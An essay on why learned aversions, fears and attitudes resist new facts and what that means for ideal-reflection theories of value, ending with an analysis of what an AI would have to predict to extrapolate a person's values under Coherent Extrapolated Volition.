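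Knowing that something is irrelevant may not stop people from storing a value for it. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants chose between two coloured options, and only the colour affected their chance of winning a coin. Everyone had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. Yet when two new colours appeared, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side of the screen again if it had just won them a coin. The effect is small, but it persisted in 158 people who practised on three consecutive days, and it cost participants money.

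The division between the two kinds of value isn't strict. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports that people who knew how a task worked later rated its shapes partly according to what they had worked out. In 21 people who hadn't been told which feature mattered, only past rewards affected the ratings. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain may use its model to retrain stored values during rest or sleep. Vividly imagining a safe plate of prawns might then have a little of the effect of eating one.

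Computed values can also depend on experience. A rat that is short of salt for the first time may not work for it until it has tasted salt in that condition and found it good. Ruth knows that prawns are safe, but she doesn't know how they would taste to her now.

Moral values may be partly stored too. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, people relied more on moral rules after seeing rules turn out well, and more on weighing costs and benefits after seeing that succeed. The effect was stronger on their choices than on their judgments of what was right. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* proposes that people store values for harmful actions especially readily, much as they may be predisposed to fear snakes. That could explain why someone might flinch from an act even after agreeing it would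 hurt nobody.

### How a repulsive cue became attractive

Besides plans and habits, people have Pavlovian reactions, which a cue provokes directly, whether or not the reaction achieves anything. Ruth recoils from the smell of prawns even when nobody is offering her any. Dayan and Berridge note that theorists had usually assumed such reactions depend on stored values and would therefore change only through new experience.

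Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that this isn't always so. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always appeared before salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, was squirted into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from this lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Another lever came before sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it.

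After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and chewed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and kept ignoring a third lever that predicted nothing. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the attraction partly reversed, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water again.

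The rats had learned earlier to associate the lever with a salty taste, and an inborn appetite changed how they valued that taste. They couldn't have learned that the salt would now taste good, because they hadn't tasted it in their new condition, and as far as anyone can tell, they weren't reasoning about a deficiency. So a value that facts and repetition don't change can still reverse quickly when the body changes.

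This was a small experiment on one nutrient, and the rats disliked the salt for its taste, not because it had made them ill, so extreme hunger might not have the same effect on Ruth's aversion to prawns. But the result means that a reaction's persistence under ordinary conditions is poor evidence that it can't change.

### Alief

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for a reaction that can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble. Gendler describes an alief as three things that a situation sets off together: a way of seeing it (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and an urge to act (get off). She also applies the idea to Rozin's students and their sugar water labelled as cyanide. Because aliefs depend on habit and appearances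 rather than evidence, Gendler recommends practice and redirecting attention.

Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino object that the three parts of an alief don't need to occur together. The shock experiments support this objection, since people's sweating and dislike changed separately. Eric Mandelbaum argues that if an alief represents the walkway as dangerous, it is hard to distinguish from a belief, and if it is only a chain of associations, it can't explain such specific behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that the trembling visitor partly believes the walkway is safe and partly doesn't, because believing something includes being disposed to feel and act accordingly.

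The word is a convenient label for Ruth's reaction to a harmless house spider. It doesn't explain why a few sentences about a man's charity work could change people's dislike of his face, while years of knowing about the virus haven't changed her disgust.

### Genes and identity

Perhaps attitudes resist change when they are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins. *The heritability of attitudes* (Olson, 2001) surveyed 336 pairs of twins and found significant heritability in six of nine groups of attitudes, though experiences that twins don't share accounted for most of the variation. According to Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions*, attitudes to reading, abortion and the death penalty had some of the closest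 genetic links.

Schwab (2014), in *Social influence constrained by the heritability of attitudes*, tested whether more heritable attitudes are harder to change. In groups of three, 96 students discussed one more heritable topic, such as the death penalty or open-door immigration, and one less heritable topic, such as access to birth control, for six minutes each. On a seven-point scale, their attitudes moved by an average of 0.71 points on the more heritable topics and 0.91 on the less heritable ones. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Groups also converged more on the less heritable topics, but this analysis left out eight of the 32 groups, and the students may have argued about the death penalty more often before the study.

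In *The temporal stability of in-group favoritism is mostly attributable to genetic factors*, Lewis and Bates (2017) studied stability over time, which is different from resistance to deliberate effort. Heritability also can't explain Ruth's reaction to prawns, which began with a virus at a wedding. A heritable trait can change a great deal, as height did when children began to eat better.

Another simple explanation is that people resist changing whatever is central to who they think they are. In 2016 Jonas Kaplan and his colleagues argued against the political and non-political beliefs of 40 people with strong liberal views. The political beliefs changed less, which fits this explanation, although the participants may also have known more about the political subjects.

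But identity can make an opinion easier to change. In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy. Many became more favourable to it, and strong Republicans were among the most likely to do so. They changed their view of the policy without giving up their loyalty. Identity also does not explain resistance in general, since people keep a learned liking for an invented brand and phobias they would gladly lose.

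The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Facts | Exposure | New pairings | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links and statements | Change considered opinions, and quick reactions if the facts affirm something new | No firm prediction | Change quick reactions, and usually opinions | Prompt corrections also changed quick reactions |
| Statements only | Change any evaluation that depends on the belief they correct | Changes it if the person draws a new conclusion | Same as exposure | Anaesthetised rats learn taste aversions |
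| Computed values | Change them at once | Changes them if it brings news | Same as exposure | Rats may need to taste salt before they will work for it |
| Stored values | Leave them unchanged | Changes them gradually | Change them gradually | Reasoning about a task affected later ratings |
| Pavlovian reactions based on stored values | Leave them unchanged | Weakens them gradually | Change them gradually | Rats approached the salt lever without new experience, and news stopped people sweating |
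| Alief | Have little effect | Weakens it through habit | Create new habits | Feelings and bodily reactions changed separately |
| Heritability | Have less effect on more heritable attitudes | Same as facts | Same as facts | One illness can create a lasting aversion |
| Identity | Have less effect on central attitudes | Same as facts | Same as facts | Loyal Republicans changed their views to match Trump's |

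## Do theories of ideal reflection give the right verdict on desires that will not move?

Whichever of these explanations is right, learning facts changes some evaluations but not others. This is a problem for idealized reflection accounts, which appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions. The American philosopher Richard Brandt addressed the problem more directly than most. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he spent almost a hundred pages on research into learning and psychotherapy, and used that research to define which desires are rational.

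### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic, without first assuming that anything is good or bad. He asked what would happen to a desire if the person brought the relevant information to mind repeatedly, at suitable moments and as vividly as possible. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it would survive the process or be created by it, and irrational if it wouldn't survive. Brandt then proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired". Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that this was meant to turn questions about value into questions that evidence could answer.

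Brandt's term "cognitive psychotherapy" is misleading, because he allowed only reflection and left out much of what therapists do. Nobody may reward or scold the person, teach her to relax, or sway her by being someone she admires, because any of these might change her desires for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth.

Brandt applied the test to things people want for their own sake. If Ruth wants to catch a bus because she thinks it goes to the sea, she will stop wanting to catch it once she learns that it doesn't. It is less obvious that facts could weaken her love of the sea.

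Brandt thought, based on the conditioning research of his day, that facts could often weaken such desires. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes the three ways of unlearning a liking that Brandt took from that research. Counterconditioning pairs the liked thing with something unpleasant. Inhibition, like extinction, removes the pleasant thing that used to come with it. In discrimination, the person reminds herself how the thing differs from others that resemble it. Brandt relied most on discrimination, which a person can do just by thinking. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit her can keep reminding herself how her neighbour's elderly spaniel differs from that dog.

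Brandt expected facts to weaken other mistaken desires. A student may want to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be rich, when they would rather he was happy. Someone who has never tried a humble job may look down on it because everyone around her does. Brandt also included desires that come from early deprivation, such as a craving for wealth in someone who grew up poor. Piper doubts that reflection would cure this craving. A rich woman who thinks about her poor childhood may congratulate herself on how far she has come and want money as much as ever.

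### An aversion that survives because it ignores the facts

Suppose Ruth tries Brandt's procedure on her disgust at prawns. Every evening for a month she pictures the virus, the other guests who caught it and all the prawns she ate safely before the wedding. If her aversion is like those of Bernstein's chemotherapy patients, it will survive the month and so be rational by Brandt's definition.

Brandt acknowledged that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that "by my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett thinks this should have worried Brandt more. A man who eats compulsively may know exactly what it is doing to him, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after losing his family and his job. One could insist that neither man fully appreciates the facts, but if the only evidence for this is that he still has the desire, the test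 is no longer empirical.

Brandt could point out that by calling a desire "rational" he meant only that it is not irrational, and that he denied a person would be irrational to lack it. His verdict on Ruth is also sensible in one respect, because she has a good reason to order something else as long as prawns make her gag.

However, her affection for an old friend would survive a month of thinking too, and Brandt's definition treats the affection and the disgust alike. The affection survives because Ruth has considered what her friend is like and still cares about her, whereas the disgust survives because whatever produces it does not respond to what caused the illness. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of the test. Either any desire that survives is rational, whatever the reason, or certain desires survive because they are rational. The second reading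 might exclude the disgust, but to apply it we would already need to know what makes a desire rational, which is what Brandt was trying to define.

Sennett suggests an amendment under which a desire is irrational if the facts weaken it, rational if they create or strengthen it, and neither if they have no effect. Ruth's disgust would then be neither rational nor irrational. But so would her affection for her friend, unless a month of thinking strengthened it, and the same may be true of much of what people care about most.

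Brandt's insistence on reflection alone has another odd result. Three hours with a spider would probably reduce Ruth's fear a great deal, but exposure of this kind isn't reflection. If thinking alone doesn't change the fear, it still counts as rational. Brandt could allow exposure as an especially vivid way of presenting the facts. But he would then have to say where to check the result, since Ruth might be calm in the therapist's office and terrified in her cellar, and his definition doesn't determine which reaction counts.

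In Luck and Lipp's experiment, people stopped fearing a face once they were told that the shocks had ended, but they still disliked the face. By Brandt's test, their fear was irrational and their dislike was rational.

### Values that vivid facts would destroy

Brandt's procedure might also remove desires that nobody would call mistaken. In 1990 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined that a vivid awareness of people's innards might make him too disgusted to eat with others, even though he would have learned nothing that counts against doing so.

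In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) gives similar examples. Someone who fancies tripe for dinner might lose the desire if he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from. Someone who wants to spend her life with a man might change her mind if she knew every thought he had ever had. Hubin sees no reason for either of them to give up the desire now, since neither will ever have to face those facts so vividly. If the desires would disappear, it is because the diner is squeamish and the woman insecure. There is no particular reason to expect the facts to cure the squeamishness instead, though we may hope they would.

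Hubin contrasts these cases with a friend who wants to buy shares in a company that is about to collapse. Learning this would end her desire, and it should, because she wanted the shares only to make money. He concludes that Brandt's test shows only whether a desire would survive learning the facts, when what matters is whether it should.

Repetition might also make people get used to the facts, as Rozin's medical students got used to preserved corpses. Suppose an aid worker pictures starving children every evening, because their hunger is the fact most relevant to her wish to help them. After a year she may feel very little. Brandt would have to conclude that her compassion was irrational, though she has learned nothing new since the first evening. He could limit the number of repetitions, but extinction takes many, so a limit low enough to protect her compassion might leave most mistaken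 fears untouched.

Hubin allows that a desire can be irrational because of its effects on a person's other desires. This lets us criticise Ruth's fear without asking whether it would survive reflection. She wants to use her cellar and the fear prevents her, so she has a reason to get rid of it. The drawback is that a person whose desires fit together well escapes criticism, however terrible those desires are. David Hume's example is someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Hubin accepts this consequence, but most defenders of ideal reflection theories hope to avoid it.

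### Can anyone know what would survive?

In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman objected that no single way of representing a fact is the most vivid. Ruth could learn how lambs die from a table of figures, a film or the memoirs of a kindly farmer. All three might be accurate and still affect her differently. Kalla and Broockman's voters, for example, responded to conversations that included an exchange of stories but not to arguments alone. If the film would put Ruth off lamb and the memoirs wouldn't, Brandt has to say which of them reveals her rational desire, and he can't work that out from the facts about lambs.

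Brandt worried that his test might condemn almost everything people have learned to like. A child may come to love Christmas carols because they accompany presents. If she reminded herself often enough that a carol is not a present, her love might fade a little. The same might be true of affection for one's mother. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that such reminders "would actually diminish it".

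Piper objects that this reply changes nothing, because we can still only imagine what would actually happen. If Brandt had written "will actually diminish it", he would have drawn a real distinction, but then nobody could call a desire irrational until someone had tried to extinguish it.

The objection goes too far. A wine glass would break if dropped on a stone floor and a rubber ball wouldn't, and this is a real difference between them even if nobody ever drops either. The difficulty is finding out what would happen. We know about wine glasses because people have dropped so many, and therapists have treated enough spider phobias to make a fair guess about Ruth's. But nobody has put thousands of people through Brandt's procedure to see what happens to their patriotism or love of music.

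Intuition is not much help either. The people who tried to predict the results of Luck and Lipp's experiment predicted the opposite of what happened. Anyone who had only seen Robinson and Berridge's rats avoid the salt lever would have been confident, wrongly, that the repulsion was permanent.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Many later philosophers kept Brandt's interest in what an informed person would want but changed the question. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has the same psychology but knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation. Lonnie-Plus can also picture any outcome vividly and makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. We ask him what he would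 want to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. He chooses clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

Lonnie-Plus's desires for himself don't matter. For instance, he doesn't need more information, because he already has all of it, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some. For Railton, facts about Lonnie make fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. They include the tastes Lonnie already has and his ability to acquire new ones.

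This works well for Ruth. Ruth-Plus may feel as sick as Ruth at the thought of prawns, but she can still want Ruth to get over it. She knows how likely gradual exposure is to work and how unpleasant it would be. She might decide that prawns aren't worth the trouble when there is so much else to eat, but that being able to use the cellar is worth an afternoon of exposure to a spider. Whether the aversion would survive reflection no longer determines the verdict. Hubin's diner could likewise have an adviser who can't bear to think about tripe but wants him to enjoy his dinner.

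But the advice still depends on what the adviser, Ruth-Plus, cares about, and she is Ruth after receiving an enormous amount of information. Railton admits in a footnote that so much information could disturb the desires it is supposed to reveal. He compares this to the way asking people about their preferences can change their answers, and says we need a theory of such disturbances, which he doesn't provide. If knowing about all the suffering in the world has numbed Ruth-Plus, she may advise Ruth with little concern for her. We could require Ruth-Plus to care about Ruth, but then what is good for Ruth would depend heavily on that concern and not on information alone.

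Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a related objection using the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and lives near a music festival. With full information, he might become a music lover and want his ordinary self to go. But if the ordinary David feels nothing for music, it is hard to see how going would benefit him. Similarly, a Ruth who had learned to love prawns might recommend them to the actual Ruth, who would be unable to swallow them.

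Railton can answer that the adviser takes the actual person's condition into account, and would recommend only a small first step. Zhuang would respond that the advice then rests on Ruth's present attitudes, so her good is less independent of her own mind than Railton wanted. Railton needed that independence because he was defending moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks. Losing some of it seems to matter little to someone who only wants to know what would be good for Ruth.

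### Wanting to want

Another way to repair theories of ideal reflection is to appeal to people's desires about their own desires. On Lewis's account, to value something is to desire to desire it, and a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Ruth is averse to prawns but doesn't want to be, so her disgust is no sign that prawns are bad. Similarly, Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to, so his craving is no sign that the drug is good. On this account, a reaction that people don't want to have isn't evidence of what is good or bad, even if they can't get rid of it.

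But people's wishes about their desires also have causes. Most of the men in Dehlin's survey of Mormons had tried to stop being attracted to other men. On this account, if they wanted to desire only women, that is what they valued, and their attraction, like the addict's craving, was not part of what they valued. A man who later comes to accept being gay would say that the wish was the mistake. Lewis could reply that the wish would have gone if the man had been able to imagine a happy life with another man in full detail. Perhaps it would, but if he learned a dread of sin in childhood, the dread may be as resistant to imagination as Ruth's disgust is to news about a virus. Lewis would then have to count the wish that dread produced as one of the man's values.

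It is also unclear why a second-order desire (a desire about desires) should outrank an ordinary one. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith that if value comes from desires, there is no reason to consult second-order desires instead of whichever desire is strongest.

Smith himself proposes that something is desirable if we would desire it once we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has adjusted her desires until they form a coherent set. Ruth likes crab and mussels, thinks prawns are good food and enjoys eating what her friends eat. Her disgust at prawns doesn't fit with these attitudes, so a fully rational Ruth wouldn't have it.

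Smith describes what Ruth's desires would be if they followed her judgements as they should, whereas Brandt predicts what a month of thinking would do to them. In the 1989 symposium where Lewis also presented his account, Smith discussed people who can see that something is good but are too tired, ill or despairing to want it. He argued that this gap between judgement and desire is a failure of rationality. A conditioned aversion seems to be another cause of such a gap.

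Of the repairs, this one deals most simply with Ruth's disgust, but desires can usually be made coherent in more than one way. Ruth's would also become coherent if she stopped wanting crab, mussels and meals with other people. Smith can reply that Ruth would then lose more of what she cares about. Her doubts about lamb are a harder case, because she could give up either the doubts or her pleasure in eating it. Smith expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires. Coherence alone gives little reason to expect that, since a miser and a spendthrift can each have consistent desires.

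### What would an ideal self have to know?

Several philosophers have argued that nobody could be as well informed as these theories require. In Sobel's example, an adviser has to find out what each of someone's possible first kisses would be like, but after trying a few, she can no longer experience one as a first kiss. In 1994, Sobel considered the idea that she might forget each kiss before the next and regain all the memories at the end. But she would then have to compare thousands of lives that she remembered all at once, and it is unclear how that would affect her judgement.

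In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that memory is not the only difficulty, because how a life feels depends on the personality of whoever is living it. To know what a convent is like for a devout nun, the adviser would have to share the nun's faith, and to know what an atheist's life is like, the adviser would have to lose it again. Whichever personality she has when she compares the two lives will bias her towards one of them.

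Even if an adviser could know all this, she might not wish Ruth well. Sobel pointed out in 1994 that someone who has known the best possible lives might regard her ordinary self much as we would regard ourselves after severe brain damage, and might even think that self would be better off dead.

These objections are strongest when the choice is between whole lives. They are weaker when the question is whether Ruth should get used to spiders, because Ruth-Plus doesn't need to have lived other lives, such as a nun's, to answer it.

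In 2005, David Enoch asked a more basic question: why should anyone who thinks that desires make things good want to correct them? People replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be slow, and repairing it would be pointless. So philosophers who idealize desires seem to treat them as instruments that detect a good that was already there, even though they say that desires create it.

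Sobel replies that desires do have facts to get right, but these are facts about what each option would be like, not facts about value. For example, someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will first get rid of any taste of toothpaste. The tester can do this without knowing the person's favourite or thinking that one flavour is really the best. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't, in a sense, a desire for that thing. Enoch was not persuaded, as the title of his response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows.

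Sobel's reply is convincing where information is missing, but Ruth isn't missing any. She can accurately forecast that eating a prawn tonight would be horrible. After twenty gradual steps, it might be delicious. Accurate forecasts of both experiences would not settle which one counts, because her aversion could either spoil the test, as the toothpaste does, or be part of the taste that the test is meant to reveal.

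### Can people discover their true values this way?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found theories of this kind attractive, but in a 2021 essay he concluded that they can't supply an authoritative standard of value. One of his examples is a novel that turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose Ruth learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks reading it would be a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had helped her see more clearly. To apply a theory of ideal reflection to her, we would have to decide whether her ideal self would have read the novel.

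Answering requires choosing a process of idealization, and Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing one. Giving Ruth full information may not be neutral, because the values she ends up with might depend on what she learned first. Knowing everything also wouldn't settle what she should do when two things she cares about conflict. If we choose the process by her present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict, or she may be wrong about which process to trust. If we choose it by her idealized attitudes, we first need to know how to idealize them. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough, since the egoist who had read the novel would approve of having read it.

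The choice of process may not always matter. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats. Ruth's idealized selves would probably agree about spiders too, since it is hard to imagine one who wants her to stay afraid of them. They seem less likely to agree about lamb or immigration.

Carlsmith suggests treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person can consult and also overrule. The fact that Ruth would become an egoist under certain conditions is just another fact about her, and she has to decide what to make of it. On Carlsmith's view, she can't discover everything she truly values, because some of it isn't settled until she chooses.

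### Acquiring a value by practice

A person can't usually acquire a value just by choosing it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, considers someone who concludes that, given her other values, she ought to value some further thing. Reaching that conclusion doesn't yet make her value it. Approving or disapproving of one's own desires, as Frankfurt's addicts do, doesn't create a value either, because people can judge their desires only by what they already value.

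Ruth could go further and train herself to enjoy prawns by gradually getting used to eating them. If she does this because she already sees the point of enjoying them, Callard would call it self-cultivation. But Callard thinks self-cultivation can't give anyone a really new value, and adapts a paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson to explain why. If the new value follows from Ruth's old ones, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow, she had no reason to pursue it, and it just happened to her.

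Callard calls her solution aspiration. An aspirant has a dim idea of a value and works to understand it better, guided by the person she is trying to become. Suppose Ruth starts helping at a sanctuary for old sheep. She goes partly because a friend does, and partly because she suspects her friend sees something in the animals that Ruth can't. She is often bored but makes herself pay attention. If things go well, she comes to care about particular sheep, and only then understands what she was looking for.

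Callard calls Ruth's reason for going "proleptic". Part of it makes sense to her now, and the rest will make sense only to the person she becomes. Ruth's present desires cause her to go to the sanctuary, but they succeed or fail by the standards of the later Ruth, who understands sheep better.

This is closer than Brandt's procedure to what seems to change people in practice, such as the weekly challenges that Hudson and colleagues' students completed. Piper similarly objects to Brandt that if desires are settled dispositions to act, people would have to form them by habituation, and exposure to facts and logic couldn't produce them.

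But a person can also aspire to something worthless. A young man might work just as patiently at becoming a ruthless dealmaker, learn to love it and be grateful that he persevered. By his new standards, he would have succeeded. The egoist novel raises the same difficulty, because nearly any change will look like progress to the person who has undergone it.

Hard work also doesn't guarantee that a value or desire will change, as the Mormon men found. Someone who fails as they did may have used the wrong method, but he may also have had no need to change.

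## What would an AI have to predict in order to extrapolate a person's values?

Philosophers can define Ruth's good as whatever a fully informed Ruth would want and leave open what that is, but an AI that had to act on the definition would need to work it out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligent AI this task for everyone on Earth. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and had developed further, and act on whatever they would broadly agree on.

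Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, so Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B.

An AI powerful enough to grant any wish could do great harm by doing exactly what people ask. People's present moral views may also be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell an AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky expected some practices that seem normal now to horrify later generations, as slavery horrifies us. He also didn't want programmers to permanently impose their own morality on everyone. According to Arbital, people who disagree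 about morality might still accept the proposal, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it.

Yudkowsky expected to revise the details almost immediately, and Arbital describes the goal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligent AI. But any version of the idea requires the AI to predict how a mind would change.

### Each clause as an operation on a mind

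Yudkowsky sums up the goal as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. He described how an AI could find this out using a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would estimate how a person's opinions would change if she were given new knowledge, thought for a year, and grew up for another fifty. Each condition in his summary is therefore a change the AI would make to its model of a person's mind.

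Knowing more corrects a person's beliefs, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. Thinking faster lets a person reason further from the same beliefs. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week of thought.

The AI would also have to predict what a person would want after becoming the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that the real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. When the AI models Fred with less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

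If the extrapolation includes people growing up farther together, the AI must also predict years of life among other people, because someone who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would turn out differently. Arbital's version for a single person gives that person more knowledge, more arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control, but leaves out those years with others.

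Yudkowsky also proposed ways to judge how far to trust the extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "muddle" is how much they contradict each other. "Distance" is roughly how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as she is now, ranging from wishes she would readily agree with to wishes she would find incomprehensible.

### Extrapolating Ruth

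Suppose an AI has an accurate model of Ruth and can apply any of these operations to it. Judging by the experiments on tastes, fears and opinions, the operations would have roughly the effects in the table. Facts and extra thinking share a column because both are forms of reflection.

| Reaction | Facts and more thinking | More experience | Becoming who she wishes to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust at prawns | Stays, since she already knows about the virus | Probably fades if she eats prawns in small steps | Goes, since she wants to be rid of it |
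| Fear of spiders | Mostly stays | Falls a great deal if she spends time near spiders | Goes, for the same reason |
| Liking for lamb | Stays, though her doubts grow and she may buy less | Depends on whether she spends the time with roasts or with sheep | Unclear, since she enjoys lamb but doubts that she should eat it |
| Opinion about immigrants | May change if the facts contradict the belief behind it | Usually shifts slightly | Stays, since she thinks she is right |

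Facts mainly affect what Ruth thinks about lamb and immigrants, while her wishes about herself mainly affect her disgust and fear. An AI that could only add facts would conclude that Ruth wants never to eat a prawn again. If it could also make her more like the person she wishes to be, it would conclude that she wants to enjoy prawns.

Experience is harder to specify. If the AI predicted only another fifty years of Ruth's ordinary life, it would predict that she keeps avoiding prawns and the cellar, so both reactions might well survive. To get the results in the table, the AI would have to add a course of exposure that Ruth would never have taken, and someone would have to choose that course.

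The order of the operations can also change the result, even when the person and the facts are the same. Suppose Ruth's main wish about lamb is to enjoy it at Sunday lunch with her family without feeling guilty. If the AI first makes her more like the person she wishes to be, she stops feeling guilty. When it then adds the facts about slaughterhouses, they trouble her only briefly, and she goes on eating lamb contentedly. But if the AI adds the facts first, her doubts may harden into a conviction, and she may start wishing that she didn't enjoy lamb at all. Making her the person she wishes to be then removes the enjoyment, and she becomes a contented vegetarian.

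Yudkowsky saw that the AI would need an order of evaluation. It should first ask which desires Fred wants included in his volition, then work out what that volition is. For Ruth, this means that her present self chooses which desires to exclude, and she would discard her disgust and keep her opinion about immigrants. Yudkowsky allows for repetition, so a better-informed Ruth could revise the choice and a still better-informed Ruth could revise it again, but the process has to start from her as she is. He would also let the AI try a second order if the first produced no agreement among people, and give up if that failed too, though even three operations, used once each, have six possible orders.

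### Does reflection converge?

The order would matter less if every order eventually led to the same result. Philosophers have tested whether it does with computer models of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgements about particular cases to fit each other.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten agents. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and each agent's principle is a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Suppose an agent accepts anything that differs from YYYN in at most one feature, but then has an intuition that it should accept NYYY, which differs in two. It could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, loosen the limit or move the central case. If it moves the central case, it could choose either NYYN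 or YYYY, since each differs from NYYY in only one feature. An agent that chooses NYYN will later accept NNYN, while an agent that chooses YYYY will reject it. Two agents that start with the same principle and the same intuition can therefore end up disagreeing.

Every agent in the model reaches an equilibrium, but the agents in a group seldom all reach the same one. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding those that accept or reject everything. All ten agents agreed only when they already had much in common, such as their intuitions, their starting principle and their way of resolving conflicts.

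The model may exaggerate the problem, because its agents never reconsider a case once they have judged it, which gives the early cases too much influence. In Freivogel's model (*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, 2023), agents can revise earlier judgements. They balance how well their theory fits their judgements, how systematic it is and how close they have stayed to where they began. Reflection brought pairs of agents closer together, though they didn't always end up with the same views.

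Both models also leave out resistance like Ruth's. Their agents can always drop a judgement that doesn't fit, as if Ruth could stop finding prawns disgusting because her disgust was inconsistent with enjoying crab.

There is less evidence about real people. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly asked 179 people about a moral dilemma set on a bridge, while the number of lives at stake rose and fell. Most gave consistent answers. About a quarter either switched at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning their answer to the same question depended on whether the numbers had been going up or down. Only hysteresis is a sign that the order mattered, so order may have affected well under a quarter of the participants.

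*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest recent case against expecting people's values to converge. It compares people's moral reflection so far to a ten-metre walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Present agreement about health and wealth is also weak evidence of future convergence, because these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing malaria, but they may disagree much more about what to do once nobody is ill or poor.

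If two copies of Ruth each took 100 steps in random directions on a flat plain, they would typically end up about 14 steps apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141. Good arguments might push both copies the same way, but they would close the gap only if they pulled the copies towards a particular view from wherever they were. Evidence can do this in a factual dispute, since a Ruth who overestimates the cost of helping immigrants and one who underestimates it will both move towards the true figure. Nobody has shown that moral arguments do the same once people agree on the facts.

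Forethought acknowledges that convergence is more likely if there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. But even then, people might reach the right beliefs and not care enough to act on them. Without such facts, each person has to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions and how far to let an argument move her from her current views. People who choose differently will probably reach different conclusions.

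### A list of values isn't enough

Ruth's brother Tom also refuses prawns, because he believes they would give him hives. Lists of what they eat, or even of what they would choose from any menu, might be identical. But if both learn that prawns are safe, Tom will probably order some and Ruth won't. To extrapolate their values correctly, the AI has to know why each of them refuses and what would change that.

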